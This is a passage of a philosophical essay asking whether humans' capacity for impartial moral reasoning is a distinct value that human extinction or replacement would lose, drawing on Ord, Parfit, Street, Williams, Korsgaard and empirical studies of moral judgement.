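# Whether humans' capacity for impartial moral reasoning is a value that could be lost

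## The claim and where it comes from

Impartial moral reasoning means working out what would be best, or most just, without giving extra weight to oneself, one's family or one's own kind, and then acting on the answer. A woman does this in a small way when she votes for a school tax that will cost her household more than it brings in, because she thinks it fair to other people's children. Some philosophers hold that humans are the only creatures known to be capable of this, that the capacity is valuable, and that losing it would be bad in itself if humanity died out or gave way to beings that lacked it. The idea belongs to the ethics of human extinction, which philosophers largely neglected until recently.

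The philosopher Toby Ord gives a short, much-quoted statement of the claim in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk that humanity will ruin its own long-term future. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He thinks other beings count too, but his definition mentions only humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument" and can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If humanity fails, he argues, an "upwards force" vanishes with it, the "capacity to push towards what is best or what is just". *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, reprints the passage, and Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'*, a paper on what that word means in debates about extinction, places the lines at pages 38 and 39 of the book.

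The lines briefly explain a definition. Ord said more in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on *The Precipice* (2020). He said that chimpanzees do not choose to save other species from extinction or work out how to protect them from natural disasters. He also said that in about a billion years the Earth will become uninhabitable and nearly every other species will die out, and that only humanity could delay this. Humanity therefore has "massive instrumental value", since its actions could affect all other species "for better or for worse". Neither remark commits Ord to the further view, on which much depends, that the upward force would be good even if it were no use to anyone.

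### The terms

A moral agent is a being that can judge what is right or good and act on that judgement, such as a juror who votes to acquit a defendant she dislikes because the evidence is weak. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally, whether or not it can make such judgements, such as a newborn baby or a mouse in a trap. Most adults are both. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) illustrates this kind of mattering by comparing a person with a painting. We have a duty not to harm a person partly for that person's own sake, whereas any duty not to damage a painting is only for the sake of the people who care about it.

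Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Many people would say that friendship has final value. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about, such as a vaccine's value in preventing disease. The same thing can have both kinds of value.

The capacity for moral reasoning is a slightly odd candidate for final value. It has no interests, so it is not a moral patient, and nobody would wrong it by letting it lapse. In Sebo's examples, the value of things without moral standing depends on beings who have it. The painting matters to its admirers, and a river may deserve strong protection because of its value to humans and other animals. Someone who thinks this pattern always holds will grant the capacity instrumental value at most, while someone who thinks a thing can be good without being good for anybody can also grant it final value.

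Extinction here means the end of humanity with no successor, for example if an asteroid leaves the Earth sterile. Replacement means the end of humanity, or of its control of the future, with other intelligent beings taking its place, for example if everyone has moved into computers and no biological humans remain. Writers disagree about which label fits that second example. Ord counts any new moral agents that we give rise to as part of "humanity", while Finneron-Burns holds that humanity would have ended even if the machines could do everything people did. Using separate terms avoids settling this dispute by definition.

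### The argument in three premises

Written out, the reasoning behind Ord's lines looks something like this:

1. Humans are the only known beings with the capacity for impartial moral reasoning (the uniqueness premise).
2. The capacity is valuable, for its own sake, for what it brings about, or both (the value premise).
3. Extinction or replacement would end the capacity, with nothing to carry it on (the loss premise).

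The conclusion is that the end of humanity would involve a distinct loss, in addition to the deaths of those alive at the time and the happy lives that never begin.

The argument depends less on the uniqueness premise than its position suggests. If the capacity is valuable and would end with us, something valuable would end with us, whoever else is known to have it. The uniqueness premise does provide evidence for the loss premise, because if we know of no other moral reasoners, we know of nobody who could carry on. The uniqueness premise is easy to defend because it covers only known moral reasoners, but for the same reason it leaves open that there are others we have not met.

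The uniqueness premise requires that every known animal and machine lack the capacity, and how likely that is depends on how much the capacity includes. Rolston, an environmental philosopher, defines it broadly and limits his claim to this planet, saying that humans are the only species on Earth with "capacities for moral consideration and action". The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan sets a stricter standard in an essay for the magazine *Tank*. He writes that humans are the only known beings who can become responsive to an "impartial demand" to make the cosmos better for all, and the only ones who can correct their beliefs about how to do so. Ord's lines mention neither impartiality nor the correction of mistakes. With both added, the capacity has four parts: to judge from an impartial standpoint, to treat the judgement as a reason, to be moved by it, and to correct it by argument. Each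 addition makes other species less likely to qualify, and makes it less obvious how much of ordinary human conduct qualifies.

The value premise can be true in two ways, which call for different evidence. If the value is instrumental, beings with the capacity have to do more good than harm, taking everyone they affect into account. Humans' record is mixed. Rolston describes humans as "the worst and the best and everything in between", and they have built factory farms with the same power that could rescue other species. If the value is final, the record matters much less, because the capacity would be worth something even if it changed nothing. A defender then has to explain why anyone should believe that.

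The choice also determines whether the loss is *distinct*. If the capacity were good only because it made future people's lives go better, its value would already be included in the total value of those lives, and listing it separately would count it twice. So the conclusion follows only if the capacity has final value, or if it does good to beings outside humanity, such as the animals in Ord's interview.

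The loss premise is true only if no other beings have the capacity, now or later. Convergence Analysis describes three ways in which moral agents might appear independently of us. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we had died out, or after we had moved elsewhere. Moral agents might also exist on other planets, now or in the future. Any of these would make the loss smaller or temporary. Convergence Analysis accepts the slightly strange result that the badness of an existential catastrophe depends partly on how likely such agents are and on what they would do with our part of the universe, though it doubts that this should much change how hard we try to prevent one. If other beings replace us, the capacity is lost only if they cannot reason morally.

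Ord's claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that seeking our own extinction would be absurd, because humans are the only known organism capable of moral evaluation and their end would mean "undercutting the existence of value itself". On this argument, to value extinction is to value non-valuing, which is a contradiction. It doesn't seem to be one. A tired man who longs for dreamless sleep wants a state in which he will want nothing, and he isn't contradicting himself. The end of evaluation also wouldn't end value, unless things are good or bad only when somebody judges them so. A deer burning in a forest fire a thousand years after the last human died would still be badly off. Ord's claim doesn't depend on the stronger one, because he says only that one valuable thing would vanish.

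### Two better-known reasons to fear extinction

People who think extinction would be terrible usually have another reason in mind, either that it would kill everyone alive or that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. The journalist Jonathan Schell separated these two reasons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war. In a passage that the economist Partha Dasgupta quotes in a book excerpt on Literary Hub, Schell calls the death of everyone in the world an unimaginably huge loss and the cancellation of all future generations a loss that is "in a sense even huger".

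Ord makes both of these cases too. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, the argument from present deaths is on pages 42 to 43, and the argument from future lives, beauty and achievement is on pages 43 to 49. Pages 53 to 56 contain another argument, from cosmic significance, on which we may be the only rational agents in the universe. This argument is similar to the claim about moral reasoning but not the same. In the versions Ord described in the interview, the rare thing was life, intelligence or consciousness, and a universe could keep all of those while nobody in it acted on a moral reason.

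Two imaginary cases distinguish the claim about moral reasoning from both of Schell's losses. In the first, everyone now alive lives a full life and nobody has children. No one dies early, but moral agents eventually die out. In the second, a vast population of contented creatures replaces us, and it never occurs to any of them to ask what they owe to anyone else. That world may hold far more happiness than ours. Someone who cares only about total happiness has nothing to regret in it, but someone who accepts the three premises does. The claim is therefore one form of what can be called the additional value view, on which humanity's continued existence has value beyond the welfare of the lives it contains.

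In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the step from 99% to 100% is much greater than the step from peace to 99%, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Someone who values the capacity for moral reasoning will agree that the second step is greater, but for a different reason, which is that the tens of millions of people who survive the lesser war can still ask what justice requires. A few thousand survivors would also preserve the capacity, so the claim alone gives little reason to prefer peace to the death of nearly everyone, unless more moral reasoning is better than less. It can be only one of several reasons for thinking extinction bad.

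The claim about moral reasoning does have an advantage over the appeal to future happy lives. Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives will be miserable but not good, in itself, to create people whose lives will be happy. On that view, it is no loss if future happy people never exist. The claim about moral reasoning does not count lives, so the asymmetry does not refute it, but the badness of creating miserable lives may still outweigh the value of moral reasoning. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, a defender of the asymmetry can reply that a long human future would contain very many miserable lives, and that goods like achievement or cosmic uniqueness cannot justify creating them.

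### Ideal goods, and the idea that value can be lost

Parfit's book also contains the claim in recent philosophy most similar to this one. On page 454 he describes people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress. Parfit explains moral progress as a continued advance towards a wholly just world-wide community. These people think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of each kind would come in future centuries. Parfit reports this view without saying that he shares it.

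Only one item on the list concerns morality, and it is an achievement, whereas Ord's lines are about a capacity. If moral progress were complete, with the just community built and running smoothly, Parfit's people would have no further moral advance to lose. But each new generation would still have the ability to see why the arrangement was just and to keep to it for that reason, and that ability would keep whatever final value it has. The philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has final value, comes closer to Ord when he includes "sensitivity to moral reasons" among the things that make humanity special.

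An older precedent is Immanuel Kant, who wrote that a creation without human beings would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without a final purpose", a line Moynihan quotes. Moynihan takes this to mean that without rational beings, no one would work towards giving nature a purpose it does not have by itself.

Kant could have that worry because of a change in outlook that Moynihan regards as recent. Moynihan says that for most of Western history, people assumed value was indestructible. Aristotle thought the arts and sciences had probably been perfected and lost infinitely often, so anything forgotten would be found again. Augustine trusted that divine justice would be done whatever people did. In 1686, after astronomers had noticed that stars die, the French writer Bernard Fontenelle was confident that new ones replace them, and concluded that no species could truly go extinct. Religious prophecies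 of the end of the world were compatible with the assumption, because they described a final arrival of justice, not a universe that carries on indefinitely with nobody left to judge it. Moynihan told the Futures Podcast, in *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, that people began to worry about extinction through natural disaster in about 1750, and about causing it themselves in about 1900.

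Moynihan sometimes describes the lesson of this history as the discovery that value is "made". This could mean that how much good there is depends on what we do, or that nothing would be good unless someone valued it. The history supports the first claim, which is all that the loss premise requires, but does not establish the second. Moynihan himself says that humans are the only known evaluators in the universe, but not the only valuable things in it.

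The older assurance that other worlds would make good our losses was slow to disappear. In 1958 Bertrand Russell argued that even a worldwide tyranny would be better than nuclear annihilation, because people have recovered from dark ages but could not recover from extinction. The philosopher Sidney Hook replied that he had some difficulty with the idea of obligations to the unborn, which seemed to treat them as millions of souls waiting their turn. If there were such souls, he said, perhaps they would "become embodied elsewhere". Moynihan answers that counting on other planets to replace what we lose is closer to theology than accepting responsibility for future generations is. That seems right as a reply to complacency, but the possibility of replacement elsewhere is also the strongest challenge to the premise that moral reasoning would be lost with us. The other species and distant intelligences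 that Convergence Analysis describes would replace human moral reasoners as Fontenelle's new stars replaced old ones, but nobody can now promise that they will appear or say how likely that is.

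## What impartial moral reasoning is, and whether it gives reasons to act

Suppose Nadia has a car and one free hour. A close friend wants a lift to the airport and will have to pay for a taxi if Nadia says no. Then a neighbour she hardly knows phones to ask for a lift to dialysis. His usual driver is ill, no taxi firm nearby can take his wheelchair, and he will miss his treatment without a lift. The neighbour's need is greater, but the friend matters more to her, and she can't help both.

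To settle this by impartial moral reasoning, Nadia needs all four abilities that make up the capacity. First, she has to judge from a standpoint that favours no one, for instance by asking what someone who knew neither of them would want her to do. From that standpoint, a missed dialysis session is plainly worse than a taxi fare. Second, she has to treat that judgement as a reason, so that the neighbour's greater need counts, for her, in favour of driving him. Third, she has to be moved by that reason to drive him. Fourth, she has to be able to correct her judgement by argument. She may have decided initially that friends always come first, and her brother may have asked whether she would accept that rule if she were the one in the wheelchair. She has the fourth ability if his question can change her mind.

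Any of the four can fail while the other three work. Nadia might be ready to act on a fair verdict but never reach one, because she always overestimates her friend's inconvenience. She might know what a neutral observer would choose and think it has no bearing on what she should do, much as an atheist can know what a religion's dietary laws forbid. She might even drive the neighbour to avoid feeling guilty, without thinking she had a reason to. She might agree that she has a reason to go, but stay on the sofa because she is exhausted. Or she might have learned as a child that sick people come first, and no argument can convince her that a neighbour with a cold who wants a lift to the cinema is a different case.

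The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes a basic evaluative tendency from full-fledged evaluative judgement. A bird that feels a pull towards feeding its chicks has the basic tendency. Full-fledged judgement requires language and includes the ability to step back from a judgement and question it. On Street's account, then, the second and fourth abilities belong together, because someone who could never ask whether the neighbour's need really is a reason would be feeling a pull, as the bird does, rather than making a judgement.

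Nadia can treat the neighbour's need as a reason without thinking that it settles the matter. Parfit held that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or those close to us, we "often have sufficient reasons to act in either of these ways" (quoted in *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly*). In one of his cases, a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer, and he thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, disagree, because they think we always have most reason to do what is impartially best. The capacity requires only recognising that the stranger's extra years count for something, which both sides accept. An impartial observer might also approve of a good deal of favouritism, since a world in which nobody put friends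 first could be worse for everyone.

### What is best and what is just

Favouring no one can mean two things, one of which is asking what would be best overall. Sidgwick's principle, which Kahane quotes in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), is that one individual's good is "of no more importance, from the point of view of the universe" than anyone else's. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) describes how a person might reach such a standpoint. He steps back from his own position until he sees himself as just one of the people in the world. From there, his headache is bad because it is a headache, regardless of who has it.

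The other is to ask what we could justify to each person affected. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. This is a form of contractualism, which, according to a review of Parfit's *On What Matters* in The New York Review of Books, treats right and wrong as duties that we owe one another as persons of equal status. Its opponents derive right and wrong from a single impartial duty to bring about the best state of affairs. John Rawls also takes the justice-based approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not.

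Scanlon describes a case in which his account of impartial reasoning and Sidgwick's give different answers. Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped under equipment and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. If we add up everyone's good, as Sidgwick did, the small disappointments of enough viewers outweigh an hour of agony, and Jones should wait. Scanlon instead compares individual objections one at a time. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, so Jones can reasonably reject a principle that leaves him there, however many people are watching.

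What the veil of ignorance implies here is less clear. Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, and he argued that people behind it would look after the worst-off. But the economist John Harsanyi had already argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. If you could be Jones or any one of a hundred million viewers, you might well accept the risk of being Jones.

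Ord's phrase about pushing "towards what is best or what is just" covers both approaches, and so does the capacity for impartial moral reasoning. People who would leave Jones until the match ends and people who would cut the broadcast to help him can both be reasoning impartially. They can then argue with each other about it, which takes the fourth ability.

### Whether such reasons apply to people who don't care

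Nadia's cousin Carl also has a car. He hears the same phone call and feels nothing. It isn't obvious that the neighbour's need gives Carl any reason to drive him.

Realists about value think impartial moral reasoning does give reasons to act. As Street defines them, realists hold that at least some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, don't depend on any of our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Nagel and Parfit are both realists, so on their view Carl has a reason and is failing to see it. Parfit's best-known argument for this uses cases about pain. In one, a man doesn't mind at all that he will be in agony next Tuesday. It is hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid the agony, and if he has one, it can't come from his present desires. Parfit also tried to extend the argument to other people's pain. If *when* a pain occurs makes no difference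 to how bad it is, an egoist has to explain why it should matter *whose* it is. According to Singer and de Lazari-Radek, he came to think that this argument had some force but wasn't decisive.

The main rival theory bases reasons on the desires we would have after fully informed, rational deliberation. Its defenders can say that the man would care about Tuesday once he had thought it through. In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, Smith examines Parfit's arguments for basing reasons on values instead and finds them unconvincing.

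Kantians answer that Carl's reason comes from the nature of practical reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains that, for Kant, Carl can know through pure reason, without any help from desire, that an act is right, and that this knowledge is enough to give him a reason to do it. Christine Korsgaard develops the idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A creature that can reflect on its desires can't simply act on them, because it has to decide whether to endorse them. Carl might endorse some of his because he is a father or a musician. But those roles give him reasons only because he is a human being who needs reasons to live by, so he must already value his own humanity, and consistency then requires him to value it in the neighbour too. This last step is difficult because an egoist will say that his own humanity matters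 to him and the neighbour's matters to the neighbour. Korsgaard replies that reasons are essentially shareable, like the meanings of words, but many philosophers have accepted the rest of the argument without accepting this step.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that there are external reasons, the kind realists want, which would hold whatever a person's motives were. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that all reasons are internal. Roughly, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Williams called these motives the person's "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction.

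On this view, people can be mistaken about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although he wants to. Carl may also have reasons he hasn't noticed. If vividly imagining the neighbour's afternoon would move him to help, he already has a reason to do so. But if nothing in him could move him to help, Williams thinks he has no reason to, although we can still call him selfish or hard.

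Williams argues that a reason must be something that could explain why someone acted. An external reason could do this only if the person came to believe in it by deliberating correctly and this belief moved him. But Williams can't see what he would be deliberating from if he had no relevant motive to begin with. Korsgaard replied that this assumes reason can't produce a motive by itself, which Kantians dispute. Realists usually reply by distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain what people do, from normative reasons, which count in favour of doing it. Carl's lack of interest shows that he has no motivating reason, but he could still have a normative one.

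The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain what makes a normative reason apply to someone it could never motivate. Williams's view also undermines the capacity for impartial moral reasoning less than one might expect. Nadia cares about being fair, so her reason to drive the neighbour is as real on his account as on Parfit's. The two accounts differ over Carl, who, if he really is that cold, isn't overlooking a reason on Williams's account.

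### Street's argument from evolution

Moral realists hold that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they have to explain how we can know them. Street argues that evolution makes this very hard. She presents her account of our evolutionary past as speculative, though she thinks its outline is secure, and her argument depends on the account being roughly right.

The argument starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. People almost everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should treat well anyone who has treated them well. Hardly anyone thinks that altruists deserve punishment, or that being related to someone is a reason to harm them. We would expect these patterns if creatures with such attitudes left more descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to experience another chimpanzee's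 help as calling for help in return.

Evolution influenced our moral beliefs indirectly. Our ancestors could inherit an unreflective pull towards returning favours, though not the belief that one ought to return them, and such pulls shaped the beliefs that people later formed. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, our considered moral views would have been very different.

A realist now has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, selection has shaped our values regardless of what is true. Street compares trusting such values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence, and likewise most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

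One objection is that we can correct our values by reflecting on them, since people have argued about morality for thousands of years and changed their minds about a great deal. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she points out that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the ordinary facts. If the ones we started with were mostly mistaken, we have been checking bad judgements against other bad judgements. If she is right, this is a serious problem for the fourth ability as realists understand it, because arguments could make Nadia's views more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth.

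Perhaps evolution favoured people who could see moral truths. Parfit suggested something like this when he wrote that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Her alternative, the adaptive link account, is that moral judgements helped our ancestors simply by getting them to do useful things, such as feeding their children. This account needs no extra moral facts and its mechanism is clear, whereas nobody has explained how perceiving an independent moral truth would help anyone survive. It also explains why we tend to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. The tracking account can't explain this tendency as the perception of a moral truth if, as many of us now think, outsiders don't deserve worse treatment.

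Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep most of our values. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, it is no mystery that our attitudes and our values agree.

Some realists think the argument proves much less. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pain is bad, evolution has given us a true belief about it, even though selection didn't favor the belief for being true. If pain isn't bad, our values are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever Darwin had discovered. That seems correct, but it doesn't help us tell which of the two situations we are in.

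### The reply from impartial benevolence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offered a different reply in 2012. They accept that evolution undermines many moral beliefs, but make an exception for universal benevolence, their name for Sidgwick's principle that we should do what is best for the well-being of all. A creature that gave its own children no more weight than it gave strangers would leave fewer descendants, so natural selection can't have favoured the principle directly.

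Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we gain insight into morality through reason. Reason helped our ancestors survive, and it may come "as a package that could not be economically divided", in the words Hauskeller (2015) quotes in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*. If so, evolution couldn't give us the parts that aided survival without also giving us advanced physics, higher mathematics and some insight into morality. They add that thinkers in several separate traditions, including the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist ones, arrived at similar ideas.

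De Lazari-Radek and Singer then use the argument against egoism. Sidgwick had reluctantly concluded that it is just as rational to pursue one's own good as to pursue everyone's. But evolution easily explains why we would believe in looking after ourselves, so they think we should distrust that belief, which removes egoism as a rival to universal benevolence.

Hauskeller objects that the package already explains why we believe in universal benevolence. If the belief is a by-product of a generally useful ability, we don't need to suppose that it is true. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks, because we have grounds to trust mathematical reasoning that we don't have for moral reasoning. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves say in their 2016 article that a capacity for arithmetic that got the wrong answers wouldn't have helped anyone survive, whereas, as Street says,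 there is no such advantage in having only true moral principles.

The agreement between traditions isn't strong evidence either. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that those traditions mostly base duties on roles or reciprocity, and that, according to most of them, some self-love is reasonable. Blunden and Lane offer a rival explanation of universalistic morality, based on cultural evolution and the social function of its norms. For example, if wider concern helped large societies of strangers cooperate, universalistic morality could have spread whether or not it was true.

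Crisp also doubts that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism more than impartiality. He argues that evolution should produce people who favour both themselves and their relatives, whereas pure egoists favour only themselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism isn't quite what evolution would select for, but reply that looking after yourself usually helps pass on your genes, while helping strangers usually doesn't. They call their own argument persuasive but not decisive.

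Crisp has since moved some way towards them, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He imagines visiting one planet where people throw away well-being for no reason, and another where people sacrifice their own good for others and give no special weight to themselves. The people on the first planet now seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He still suspends judgement because equally competent philosophers disagree.

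Kahane's objection is more damaging. Universal benevolence gives everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply it we need other beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief more easily than almost any other, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit our preference for our own children, it should also discredit our belief that suffering is bad. Nadia would then know that her friend and her neighbour count equally, but not whether missing dialysis was bad for either of them.

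De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that we see on reflection that pain is bad, whatever evolution has led us to think. But most parents will also say, on reflection, that they should put their own children first. Perhaps pain is special, because anyone who has been in pain has felt how bad it is. Kahane answers that this experience would be a source of moral knowledge separate from the general power of reason that the 2012 argument relies on. He also argues that feeling pain isn't the same as perceiving that it is bad in the realist's sense.

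This seems to defeat the attempt to use evolution against partiality. The 2012 reply's surviving point is that there is no simple evolutionary explanation for impartial benevolence, so people who arrive at it probably do so through some combination of reasoning and culture. That fits the idea of a capacity for correcting our first inclinations, but it doesn't establish that the corrected view matches an independent moral truth.

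### If there are no independent moral truths

If Street is right that nothing is valuable independently of what anyone values, all four abilities would still exist. Nadia could still take up a neutral standpoint, count the neighbour's need as a reason, act on it, and find out from her brother that she had made a mistake. Street's antirealism allows for mistakes because what is true about someone's reasons can depend on what she would judge after thorough reflection, which may differ from what she judges now. The fourth ability would be more secure in one respect, because people would no longer be using reflection to look for independent values that it might give them no way to find.

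Kahane thinks strict impartiality is extremely hard to defend if morality is built out of human feelings, because most of those feelings are partial. Williams was happy to accept that. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he argues that we can extend our sympathies to more people and to other animals, but that we stay sane only because we cannot care equally about all the suffering in the world. Grau (2016) analyses and defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. On Williams's view, the capacity for impartial moral reasoning would be worth having in a more modest form, as a way of correcting favouritism without abolishing it.

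Williams's essay also directly challenges the value premise. He considers the suggestion that it is "simply better" for the world to contain beings with rationality, moral agency and the like, and thinks it comes from an older picture in which our special properties are "being cheered on by the universe". If he is right, realists can no longer defend the premise by arguing that the universe would lose the only beings known to see what is really good.

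But people can value a thing for its own sake, as many value friendship, without believing that it has value independent of anyone's attitudes. The capacity for impartial moral reasoning could still have final value in the sense that people care about it for itself and would still do so after reflection. It could also have instrumental value, because it leads people to relieve suffering that they, and the animals who suffer, want to end. Its value need not end when the last person dies. We can judge now, by our own standards, that a future without moral agents would be worse, just as we can judge that a distant famine is bad when nobody there has heard of us.

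The premise would lose its force for anyone who doesn't share those standards. Korsgaard's view would preserve more of that force, because she thinks that any reflective being, simply by valuing things, is committed to valuing humanity in others. If her argument fails, though, an intelligent species that replaced us and had no interest in moral reasoning wouldn't be making a mistake. We would have good reason to regret its indifference, even though the species itself would have none.

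## Whether humans have the capacity and other animals lack it

The uniqueness premise makes two factual claims. The first is that some humans have all four of the abilities that make up the capacity for impartial moral reasoning, and the second is that no other known being does, leaving machines aside for now. The first claim needs evidence, even though it can seem obvious because people argue about fairness all the time. People also argue for conclusions they have already reached, and some psychologists think most moral reasoning consists of this.

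### Whether people reason or only rationalise

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2001 paper, "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail", that a quick intuition usually settles a moral judgement and that reasoning comes afterwards to justify it, like a lawyer defending a client. In his best-known example, a brother and sister have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most of the people Haidt and his colleagues interviewed said at once that this was wrong. When asked why, they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but still knew that it was.

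If Haidt's account holds for nearly all moral thinking, people hardly ever correct a judgement by argument. But his example of Julie and Mark may exaggerate the problem. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people don't believe the pair would escape harm. If so, the reasons people give for objecting are better grounded than they seem. Haidt also wrote the story to exclude the usual reasons for objecting. A fairer test is whether reasoning can lead people to a judgement they wouldn't otherwise have made.

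Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran such a test by turning Rawls's veil of ignorance into an exercise. In one experiment, described by Marketplace (2020), Americans chose whether a real $200 donation would go to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that would cure two people in India. Some of them first imagined that they had a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. They were more likely to send the money to India. Across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang and colleagues found that the exercise made people more likely to choose whatever did the most good in total.

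A later study, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), described a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. The researchers asked whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. In the larger of their two experiments, 53% of people who went straight to the question said yes, compared with 61% of those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient. The exercise made little difference to people aged 30 or under, most of whom favoured the younger patient anyway. Among people over 60, approval rose from 33% to 62%, which removed the gap between old and young.

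That looks like people setting their own interests aside, although only 37 of the over-60s did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. Including those who failed the checks, the figure after the exercise was 55%. The result also doesn't show that the younger patient should get the ventilator. Giving people equal odds of being anyone is Harsanyi's version of the veil, and it favours the larger total almost by design. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) tried versions based on both Rawls and Harsanyi and found an effect on people's judgements about self-driving cars, but it seemed to depend on the order in which people got the information.

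Participants may only have wanted to avoid contradicting what they had said a minute earlier. An experiment with 735 people in the 2019 research is partial evidence against this. It asked about a self-driving car that could kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. One group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, so that each of the ten people counted equally, while another group imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and put themselves in other people's places, but the group with equal odds was later more willing to sacrifice the passenger. A wish for consistency could still explain the difference, because people who expected to be the passenger had probably just asked the car to spare the passenger. But a large part of correcting a judgement by argument is being bothered when what you approve of contradicts what you would want if you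 could be anyone involved.

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) found that people revised their moral judgments even without a veil of ignorance. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. When participants considered the two cases together, they tended to judge them alike. Street would point out that this made their views more consistent but not necessarily truer. Still, it is hard to describe this change of judgment as a lawyer's defence of a fixed conclusion.

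### How impartial people are

Willingness to push the man off the footbridge is a poor measure of impartiality, because it may come from indifference to him. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure impartiality separately from willingness to harm. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four concern instrumental harm, for example that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

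The researchers developed the scale with 960 people and tested it on another 282. In the second group, the two sets of answers were barely correlated (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match). People with more empathy tended to agree with the statements about helping and disagree with those about harming, while people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm. Among 81 moral philosophers, about half of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75, probably because a philosopher who accepts or rejects utilitarianism accepts or rejects both parts of it. The correlation was about as strong among the students as among their seniors, so either this consistency comes early in training or people who like consistent theories become philosophers.

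About two-fifths of the 282 respondents scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence. This result is easy to overinterpret, since agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice. Also, as *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) notes, only one of the five statements is about impartiality itself. Three others are about how much we should sacrifice, and one is about whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm.

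Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured impartiality more directly and in far more places by asking 63,788 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two equally well-off people. One was someone closer to them, such as a relative, friend or neighbour, and the other was a stranger from the same country. Another question paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world. On average, people gave about 63% to the person closer to them. About a quarter split the money equally every time.

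The interviewers asked half the respondents what would be morally right instead of what they would do. In their answers, the closer person received only 0.6 percentage points less. So most of the favouritism reflected what people thought was right, rather than a failure to live up to an impartial standard they privately accepted. They may have considered the stranger's claim and decided that family ties outweighed it, as Parfit would often allow, or they may never have considered it. Only the first involves impartial moral reasoning, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

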